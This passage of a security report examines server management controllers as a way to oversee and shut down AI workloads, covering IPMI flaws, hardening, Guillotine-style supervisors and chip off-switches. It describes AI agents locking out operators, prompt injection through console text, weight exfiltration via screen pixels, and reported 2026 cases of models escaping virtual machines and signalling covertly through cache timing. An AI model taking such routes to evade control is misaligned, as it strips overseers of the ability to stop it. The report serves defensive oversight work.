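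Authorised software can provide another route to the controller. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that cloud operators use to install systems on physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could make Ironic send commands of the user's choice to that server's controller. Separating the networks doesn't prevent this, because Ironic needs access to the controllers. The operator has to install a corrected version and limit who can deploy servers.

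### Passwords that leak before login

IPMI 2.0 has a weakness that a firmware update can't remove without departing from the standard. When someone asks to log in, the controller sends them a hash calculated from the account's password and some values they already have, before they have proved they know the password. An attacker can then hash guessed passwords on their own computer and check each for a match. The controller receives only the one login request, so it can't lock the account after too many wrong guesses.

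The security researcher Dan Farmer described this weakness in 2013. In July 2026, the Israeli company Lava published a count of controllers that still have it. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports that Lava found them with Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. On 6 May 2026 the search returned 36,872 controllers that answered IPMI, of which 24,650 gave out a password hash before login. More than 14,000 of the 36,872 were in the United States, according to The Hacker News.

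Lava matched many of the hashes to weak passwords. On 6,240 controllers the match was for an empty user name, and on 2,340 it was for a named account such as "ADMIN" with a password from a public list. If no controller is in both groups, these make up about 35% of the 24,650. BTW Media cautions that a match does not show that the login works or that anyone has broken in.

Factory passwords are weaker than they look, even when each server has its own. Supermicro's have ten capital letters, which gives 26^10, or about 141 trillion, combinations. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. HPE's are shorter, and cracking them took 32 seconds on a server with eight GPUs.

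Lava also recovered the passwords of two Supermicro controllers at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and allows outsiders to test its internet-facing systems. It reported the problem without logging in, and the company closed the exposure the same day or soon after. Two machines are too few to show how common the problem is among GPU providers, but both had current boards, so it isn't limited to old servers.

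A longer password solves the guessing problem if a computer chooses the characters at random. At the speed Lava estimated, trying every combination of 16 capital letters would take about 35,000 years. Supermicro told Lava that it would review its default passwords for future hardware.

### runZero's flaws and percentages

A long password doesn't help if an attacker can bypass the login. runZero looked for such flaws in 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. It had AI models search the code, tried to refute each suspected flaw, and tested the remaining ones in emulators and on nine physical servers. This confirmed 123 flaws, which runZero combined into 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. The flaws include login bypasses, ways to turn a limited account into an administrator's, and ways to run an attacker's code on the controller. Many of the flaws require a login first, according to TechRadar's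 *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, so an attacker without an account can't use all 123.

Kerner reports that before runZero's research, an intruder could enter roughly 12% of controllers on internal networks without cracking anything, and that the newly found flaws raised the share to about one in three. *Lights Out*, the slides for Moore's talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, gives the second figure as 30% and includes controllers with default or weak passwords in both figures. On the public internet, the share rose from 8% to 21%. The shares rose because runZero recalculated them after discovering new ways in, so the increases aren't evidence that owners became more careless.

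We can't infer much about a particular AI cluster from either percentage. A cluster often has thousands of identical servers with the same firmware and settings, so a login bypass will probably work on nearly all of its controllers or on none.

runZero's counts of exposed devices differ widely. An early announcement, runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, described a scan of about 15,000 internet-facing and 125,000 internal controllers. Moore's later slides cover 130,448 devices on internal networks, which is fairly close, but far more on the internet because he had since scanned much more of it. The other internet figures mostly count different things.

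| Internet count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 170,869 | Addresses on Moore's target list |
| 126,151 | Addresses where a device answered, including 27,796 suspected decoys |
| About 86,000 | Exposed controllers according to TechRadar, probably a slightly different version of the next count |
| 83,659 | Devices that Moore identified as management controllers |
| About 51,000 | Devices that answered IPMI according to Kerner |
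| 40,634 | Devices that answered IPMI in Moore's slides |
| 24,129 | Devices that gave out a password hash |

The gap between 51,000 and 40,634 may come from decoys, fake devices that researchers set up to attract attackers. Moore's scanner skips most of its tests on devices that look like decoys, so the smaller figure probably excludes them. Lava and runZero found nearly the same number of controllers that give out a hash (24,650 and 24,129), which makes that the most dependable figure in either study.

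Decoys also affect the comparison between the internet and internal networks, because Moore includes them in the total for his internet percentages but found none on internal networks. If the 21% is a share of all 126,151 devices, as his percentage for leaked hashes is, leaving out the decoys raises it to about 27%. That is close to the internal 30%, so controllers inside company networks may be about as easy to enter as exposed ones, once an intruder can reach them.

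### What the samples miss

Internet scans find only controllers that someone has failed to separate from the internet. Lava's count and most of runZero's internet figures therefore measure mistakes in network setup. They can't show what share of all controllers is exposed, or how well a careful AI developer protects its own.

runZero's internal sample is more relevant, because an intruder who has taken over a host starts from inside. But it comes from runZero's customers, and Moore doesn't explain how he selected it. Companies that buy software for finding forgotten devices may have more of them than average, or they may be more careful than average. The sample also doesn't distinguish AI clusters from other servers. Both Lava and runZero sell security products and so have a commercial interest in alarming results. I would trust their counts of what answered a scan more than their estimates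 of the danger.

### Which flaws have vendors repaired

Owners can fix two of IPMI's old weaknesses by changing a setting, but only one has become rare. In Moore's scan, 697 of the 40,634 devices that answered IPMI (about 2%) still completed a session in the mode that accepts commands without a password, while 7,614 (about 19%) still accepted a login with an empty user name. The hash leak, which the standard requires, affected 59% of the devices.

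The flaws that NVIDIA found are older than its article might suggest. Moore's slides list a 2023 DEF CON talk by NVIDIA on 18 bugs. NVIDIA gave AMI detailed reports so that AMI could patch the flaws, and current firmware should contain the fixes if the server's maker has passed them on.

runZero's flaws are newer, and Kerner described them as "largely unpatched" in August 2026. runZero's own notice lists OpenBMC and products from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu, but no corrected versions. The company is withholding technical details until the vendors have had time to respond. On 15 September, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a post on runZero's blog, disclosed login-bypass and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. One of them lets an attacker log in as any user, according to Kerner. Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField cards use OpenBMC, so their owners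 need to check each maker's notices for a repair.

At least one flaw that runZero came across was already public. todb's *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* concerns a Lenovo flaw, and "N-day" means that attackers and defenders both know about it. Keeping firmware current protects against flaws like this one, but not against those that only runZero and the vendors know about.

### AI agents at the console

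The operator at the other end of the channel may also be an AI agent. Some remote-console devices sold in 2026, such as the NanoKVM-Go, give agents access to the screen and keyboard through a standard tool interface. An agent can read the screen, type and check the result, much as a person would. This could be very useful for repairs. If a server stops at a startup error at night, an agent could read the message and choose the recovery system without waking anyone.

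If the repair agent is itself the system that people want to supervise, a full controller login would let it restart hosts, boot them from a disk of its choice and lock out the human operators. Giving the repair job to a second copy of the same model only partly solves this, because both copies may make the same mistakes or pursue the same unwanted goal.

A compromised host can also mislead a well-behaved agent, because it can display any text on its screen, including instructions written for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A person might fall for a false message too, but an agent with access to 12,500 consoles could act on it across the whole cluster before anyone noticed.

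Owners can reduce these risks by giving a repair agent access to one host at a time, for a limited period, and reserving the controller's administrator account for people. An external box without a power-button connection lets the agent use the screen and keyboard while people keep the power controls. The owner still has to restrict the host interfaces, in case the agent logs in as root through the box.

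Agents may also become better at breaking in. runZero's project used 38 billion input and output tokens in about a month, mostly because the models reread earlier material. Moore's team gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware and tracked twelve issues in it. Every model found the same six issues, and two other issues were each found by only one model. Experienced researchers built the tools and checked the findings, so this doesn't show that an agent could do the work alone. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an agent on the management network would be limited to published flaws.

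### Separating the network

The most important defence is to keep strangers and hosts off the management network. An attacker can't exploit even an unknown login bypass in a controller's firmware if he can't reach the controller. NVIDIA, runZero and Lava all recommend this, and it was already standard advice. According to Moore's slides, the NSA and CISA issued guidance on hardening controllers in June 2023. A directive from the same month, which Eclypsium identifies as CISA's 23-02, gave US federal agencies 14 days to remove exposed management interfaces. It doesn't bind private AI developers, but 14 days is a reasonable upper limit for them too.

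Operators usually reach the controllers through a gateway, a well-protected machine that checks who they are before passing on their traffic. One gateway would be a single point of failure in an outage like Facebook's, so a large operator should have at least two, with a login method that works when the company's main systems are down.

A separate network still leaves the controllers exposed to each other. Moore recommends giving each one its own VLAN, a virtual network that switches keep separate from the others, so that an intruder can't move from one controller to the next. The VLAN standard allows only 4,094 per network, too few for 12,500 hosts. A large cluster can get much the same effect with port isolation, a switch setting that lets each controller communicate with the gateway but not with other controllers.

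### Accounts, IPMI and logs

Each controller should have its own long, random password. Moore also recommends an unusual user name, because some controllers give out a hash only for a name that exists. An unusual name helps less on firmware like the version NVIDIA studied, which revealed valid names through its response times.

Switching off IPMI stops the hash leak completely and removes many of the login bypasses runZero describes. Kerner advises also blocking IPMI on the network, in case the controller's setting doesn't work or somebody changes it back. Before switching IPMI off, the owner has to move any monitoring that uses it to collect power readings to Redfish.

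Redfish also has security flaws. Moore's examples include one that lets an attacker run commands on the controller without logging in, and the AMI flaw that CISA listed in 2025 was also in Redfish. In Moore's internet scan, Redfish responded on 84,765 devices, twice as many as IPMI. An owner who switches off IPMI therefore still needs the separate network.

If each operator has a separate account, the owner can remove one person's access without changing everyone's password, and can see who gave a command. The owner can also limit what each person can do. Someone who only watches the hosts doesn't need permission to update firmware, and an operator who is allowed to cut the power doesn't need permission to create accounts.

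These limits need testing, because an account may have more power than its name suggests. In 19 of the 22 products Moore compared, the firmware assigns the host's serial console to "Callback", the lowest IPMI privilege level that requires a login, so an account at that level might be able to type commands on the host. Moore notes that the devices may enforce stricter limits than the firmware lists, so an owner can find out only by logging in with such an account and trying to use the console.

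The controller should send its logs to a separate machine immediately, because an intruder with enough privileges can clear the controller's own event log. NVIDIA recommends watching for changes in firmware, settings and login behaviour. The gateway and the network switches should keep records too, since a controller with altered firmware could stop sending its logs or send false ones. Controllers rarely need to contact each other, so if a switch records one trying to reach hundreds of others, the operator should assume that an intruder controls that controller.

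## Stronger designs, and what AI developers have published about their own

After an owner restricts the host interfaces and separates the management network, the controller still shares a board with its host and collects little information about the AI workload. Four proposals would change the hardware by moving the controller onto a replaceable card, giving the supervisor its own processor cores, building an off-switch into each accelerator, or making accelerators block access by their host.

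### Controllers on a replaceable card

The Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. It moves the management controller and its security chips from the server's main board to a plug-in card. Cloudflare and Lenovo designed one such card, Project Argus, for Cloudflare's own servers. The card holds an ASPEED controller, a second ASPEED chip that serves as the root of trust, and a programmable chip that handles other signals.

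Cost was one of Cloudflare's main reasons. Fast memory and processor links need a main board with at least 14 layers of expensive material, while the much slower controller works on a cheaper board with eight or ten. The card also lets an owner change the management hardware without redesigning the rest of the server, and use one OpenBMC firmware image across many server models. A single release therefore delivers fixes, along with any new flaws, to every model.

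The card makes the controller easier to replace, so after a break-in a technician can replace a suspect card and keep the server. It doesn't make the controller much harder to attack. The standard connector between the card and the main board has to carry whatever host interfaces the server uses, so the owner still has to restrict those interfaces.

Petrie and Aarne considered using this card for their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which would let an AI developer prove claims about its computing to outsiders, such as a foreign government, without revealing its models. A flexHEG has two parts, a small, auditable "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules, and an enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the accelerator. The card would be a convenient place for the guarantee processor because the card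 is easy to swap and already receives power readings. The card might also be able to read the accelerator's memory.

But the card is off the main data path, so it is easier to feed it false data without disrupting the workload. Petrie and Aarne therefore preferred a design in which everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read, so that attackers who falsified the data would corrupt their own computation.

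The network card that connects an accelerator to other servers is a good candidate for a control channel, and some data centre operators already install their own. Such a card could cut a suspicious workload off from other machines without switching anything off. But it would miss whatever stays inside one server, and Petrie and Aarne describe only a design, which developers can't buy as a product.

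### Guillotine: separate cores for the supervisor

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, normally shares a processor with the programs it confines, and those programs can sometimes get information about it from traces left in the shared circuitry. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes giving the hypervisor for dangerous AI models its own processor cores and memory. The cores that run the model have no wires to that memory. The hypervisor's cores have private connections through which they can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power.

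The model can't use any device directly, including a GPU. To use one, it writes a request to shared memory and signals a supervisor core. The supervisor core examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and puts the result in shared memory. A limit on the rate of signals stops the model from overwhelming the supervisor core with requests.

This design would show a supervisor far more than a remote console does, because the supervisor could log the model's inputs, outputs and intermediate states. It would also provide a pause that software on the host can't ignore, which Redfish's "Pause" usually doesn't provide. But an AI server sends work to its accelerators almost continuously, so checking every request could slow it down a lot. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but don't estimate by how much.

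Guillotine supplies evidence to a misbehaviour detector and acts on its verdict, but somebody else has to build the detector. The design covers only models that have finished training, so it doesn't address what a model might do during training.

Once the detector or an administrator raises the alarm, Guillotine offers six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model works normally under the usual checks.
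2. **Probation:** the supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs.
3. **Severed:** the model can't use any device, but its cores stay on so that the supervisor can examine them.
4. **Offline:** all cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables.
5. **Decapitation:** the system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before a restart.
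6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

Seven administrators control the restriction level. Five must agree to loosen it, but any three can tighten it, and the supervisor's software can also tighten it without a vote. An AI system would have to deceive five administrators to get a restriction lifted. It would also have to deceive five to block a tighter one, since three votes are enough to impose it. However, three dishonest administrators could shut the model down and keep it down by refusing to vote to loosen the restriction.

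The thresholds also affect how quickly people can act. Suppose that at night each administrator has an even chance of answering a call within ten minutes, independently of the others. At least three, enough for a shutdown, would answer about 77% of the time, but at least five, enough for a restart, only about 23%. A night-time shutdown is fairly likely to go through, while a restart would probably wait until morning.

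### One lost heartbeat

Guillotine also shuts down if the supervisor loses contact with its administrators. The supervisor cores and the administrators' console regularly exchange short messages called heartbeats. If either side fails to receive one, the system goes to the "offline" level.

Mickens and colleagues don't specify an interval, so suppose the console sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. One arrives at 03:00:00, but the console then restarts after a software update and misses the next. At 03:00:10, the supervisor takes the system offline, which cuts the power and erases the contents of memory, including any evidence of what the model was doing. The console is working again a minute later, but loosening the level takes five votes. At the odds above, the harmless restart will probably keep the model offline for the rest of the night.

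False shutdowns like this could be common in a large cluster. One heartbeat every ten seconds is 8,640 a day for each machine. If one heartbeat in a million is lost by accident, a single machine will shut down falsely about every 116 days, and a cluster of 2,048 machines will have about 18 false shutdowns a day. Guillotine's console has dedicated wiring, which should lose fewer messages than an ordinary network, but the console can still crash.

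The obvious remedy is to shut the machine down only after several missed heartbeats in a row. Requiring three would nearly eliminate false shutdowns from isolated losses, but after a real loss of contact the machine would run for up to 30 seconds instead of ten. Three would still be too few if the console takes a minute to restart, so either the time limit has to be longer than any routine interruption or a second console has to take over. In an outage like Facebook's, heartbeats sent over the out-of-band network would stop everywhere, and every machine that relied on them would shut down.

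Tolerating a few minutes of missed heartbeats seems reasonable because it means fewer false shutdowns. In July 2026, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from an alert to stopping its evaluations, so an extra two minutes would have mattered little. The case for a shorter limit is stronger if a model could do serious damage within those minutes. As a compromise, the supervisor could use Guillotine's levels to sever the model after the first missed heartbeat, which preserves its memory, and cut the power only if the heartbeats don't resume. The voting rule would then need an exception so that a model severed by a brief fault could resume without five people's approval.

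Heartbeats detect only a loss of contact. If the link works but the detector misses the model's misbehavior, the heartbeats continue normally and nothing triggers a shutdown. Changing the heartbeat interval won't prevent this kind of failure, because it depends on the detector.

Guillotine is a design by Mickens and colleagues that has not been built, and it would need new processors as well as new software. They want the software to be mathematically proven correct, which others have done for small hypervisors with great effort. They also want inspectors to visit in person, partly to check that an AI system hasn't persuaded a technician to add hardware.

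### Off-switches that need regular permission

An off-switch inside the accelerator would work even if an intruder controlled both the host and its management controller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Embedded off-switches get the third rating, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

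Petrie's design, the most detailed that Ansari discusses, would spread thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some circuitry that the chip needs, and has a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To renew the allowance, the block needs a licence signed by whoever controls the switch. It checks the signature with a public key built into the chip, and a fresh random number for each licence prevents anyone from reusing an old one. When the allowance runs out, the block halts its circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100.

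Another scheme in Ansari's survey reduces an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance. That would make a large training run pointless, but it might not stop an agent. A GPU that normally generates 1,000 tokens a second (an invented figure) would still generate ten, or about 40 characters of text, which is fast enough for an agent to type commands.

A compromised host couldn't forge a licence without the signing key, and withholding licences from its accelerators would only stop them sooner. The weakness is that an operator who refuses to renew a licence has to wait for the remaining allowance to run out. If each licence covers a day's work, a suspicious workload can continue for up to a day. Licences that cover a few minutes would stop it sooner, but a short failure of the licence server could stop every accelerator, as with heartbeats.

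A developer supervising its own hosts can already cut their power at the power strip within seconds. The chip-level switch would be a useful backup if that failed, but it provides no information about the workload and leaves the host's main processors running. It is more valuable to someone who doesn't control the building, such as a government that wants to disable smuggled chips.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever can withhold licences gains leverage over every country that uses the chips, which many governments would find unacceptable. Some proposals would require several governments to agree, but nobody has worked out the details, such as what happens when one of them doesn't respond. If the developer holds its own signing key, the political problem mostly disappears, but remote disablement no longer restrains the developer. Anyone who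 stole the key could also keep the chips running against the developer's wishes.

Ansari cites an estimate that new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on new hardware of this kind until the older accelerators are no longer useful for frontier AI.

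A firmware update might add a licence requirement to existing accelerators much sooner. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone with physical access could defeat such an update by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. This is a serious weakness in a treaty between rival governments, but it matters less for supervising an AI workload, which would have to persuade a person to tamper with the chip. The developer would still need the manufacturer's cooperation, because the accelerator normally accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

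### Accelerators that block their host

Host software normally manages the accelerators and can read data in their memory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would remove that access. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, although according to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

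Under the draft, data travels to the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory, decrypts the data and computes. It then encrypts the results before restoring the host's access so the host can collect them. Even root on the host can't override the block. The accelerator also runs only signed code and accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer.

Today's chips meet only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the B200's generation, depends on a protected area of the host's main processor rather than on the accelerator itself. Even with signed code, a compromised host could extract data by running permitted operations in an unusual order. The draft suggests that the accelerator's firmware could check the order, but it is unclear whether this is practical for ordinary training and inference.

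These measures would protect a model's weights from a compromised host, but they may also hide the workload from its supervisor. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's current version of this protection also blocks direct memory access by other companies' devices, so a monitoring card couldn't read the accelerator's memory unless NVIDIA changed the protection. An intruder who got code signed could then run it where neither the host nor the management controller could inspect it, though both could still see its power draw.

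The developer can avoid most of this problem by running a monitor inside the protected area, as signed code on the accelerator. The developer can also inspect the model's tool calls where they leave the accelerator, since the machine that carries out a command has to be able to read it. Either way, the developer has to plan the monitoring before deploying the protection.

Another measure in the draft conflicts with the remote console. The systems that hold the weights would sit in an enclave with a hardware limit on outgoing data, so that copying the weights out would take impractically long. With a limit of one megabit per second, for example, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. But a single remote console used about 2.8 megabits per second in James's early prototype, nearly three times that limit.

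Exempting the console from the limit would be risky, because a compromised host could encode the weights as pixel patterns on its screen. At 2.8 megabits per second, an attacker could copy them out in about 33 days. The owner would have to count management traffic towards the limit, keep the operators inside the enclave, or give outside operators only text and power controls.

The draft treats a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developer doesn't want, as a kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to help against this threat too, but version 0.1 leaves measures specific to misaligned AI for later revisions. A developer that followed the whole draft would have well-protected weights, but might still lack a dependable way to detect and stop a misaligned model of its own.

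### The designs compared

The table judges each design by the five premises, along with the two tools that most operators can already buy.

| Design | Works when the host has crashed | Shows what the workload is doing | Acts without the host's help | Resists a compromised host | Resists unauthorised people | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary management controller | Usually, unless power or its network fails too | Very little | Yes, for forced power-off | Only if the owner restricts the host interfaces | Only with a separate network and sound login | In nearly every server |
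| Switched power strip | Yes, if its own network works | Power draw only, on models that measure it | Yes | Yes, if the host can't reach it over the network | Needs the same network protection | Available |
| Replaceable controller card | Same as an ordinary controller | Same as an ordinary controller | Same as an ordinary controller | Slightly better, because recovery is easier | Same as an ordinary controller | Available |
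| Guillotine | Probably, but it shuts down if the supervisor fails | Yes, but it needs a detector | Yes | Yes, if the design works as intended | Better, because changes need several administrators | No prototype reported |
| Off-switch in the accelerator | Yes, the licence still runs out | No | Yes, after a delay, for the accelerator only | Yes, if the chip is sound | Depends on who holds the signing key | Needs research |
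| Accelerator that blocks its host | Provides no separate channel | Less than before, unless a monitor runs inside | Provides no stop command | Protects the accelerator, not the controller | Doesn't protect the controller's login | Partly available |

The power strip does well for such a simple device, mainly because it has no data connection to the host on the server board. The operator still needs another way to decide when to use it. Guillotine is the only design in the table meant to provide both the evidence for that decision and the means to stop the model.

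### What AI developers have published

AI developers have mostly used software for containment. A 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies for handling severe risks from their most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic described their containment in more detail after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

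Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier now checks for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By contrast, an operator usually sends a forced power-off command only after the action has happened. However, the classifier works only if it recognises the action and the software that enforces its decision is intact.

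Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and expanded "host-level observability" so that unexpected behaviour shows up as it happens. Anthropic doesn't say whether software on the host collects this information. If it does, a compromised host could falsify the information.

OpenAI had a smaller warning before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows its full sequence of actions.

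The monitoring became much broader in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. A management controller can't supply this kind of evidence, which covers the model's reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI also wants its network controls to keep working if an intruder compromises any one workload or supporting service.

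In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines also recommend keeping records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can rewrite, and automatically pausing a run when a serious alert reaches the person on call, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Like a separate recorder on a serial console, such storage protects existing records from tampering. If a safety case relied on staff being able to power off hosts, it would need evidence that the controllers or power strips work even when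 the hosts are compromised.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI gave its agents a stored copy of web material instead. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack this arrangement. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, and Engadget reports that they also found a way to signal to each other through the timing of a processor's cache. OpenAI says it has fixed flaws in several virtual machine systems and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

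The escapes matter for management controllers because a virtual machine often separates an AI workload from the host interfaces. The cache signals support Guillotine's argument for giving the supervisor separate circuitry, although two models sharing a cache on Guillotine's model cores might still be able to signal to each other.

By November, OpenAI was using three barriers around models in training: sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits the company to monitoring every internal use of frontier models with tools. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That is fast enough for most purposes, if the software that carries out the order still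 works. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff need to notice a problem and decide to give the order, which caused most of the delay in July.

Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's mentions management controllers. This doesn't show that either company neglects them. Both may keep the details private to avoid helping attackers, or leave the controllers to the companies that run their data centres. An outsider can't tell from these posts whether an agent with root on one of their hosts could reach its controller, or whether staff have practised shutting down a compromised host without relying on the host itself.
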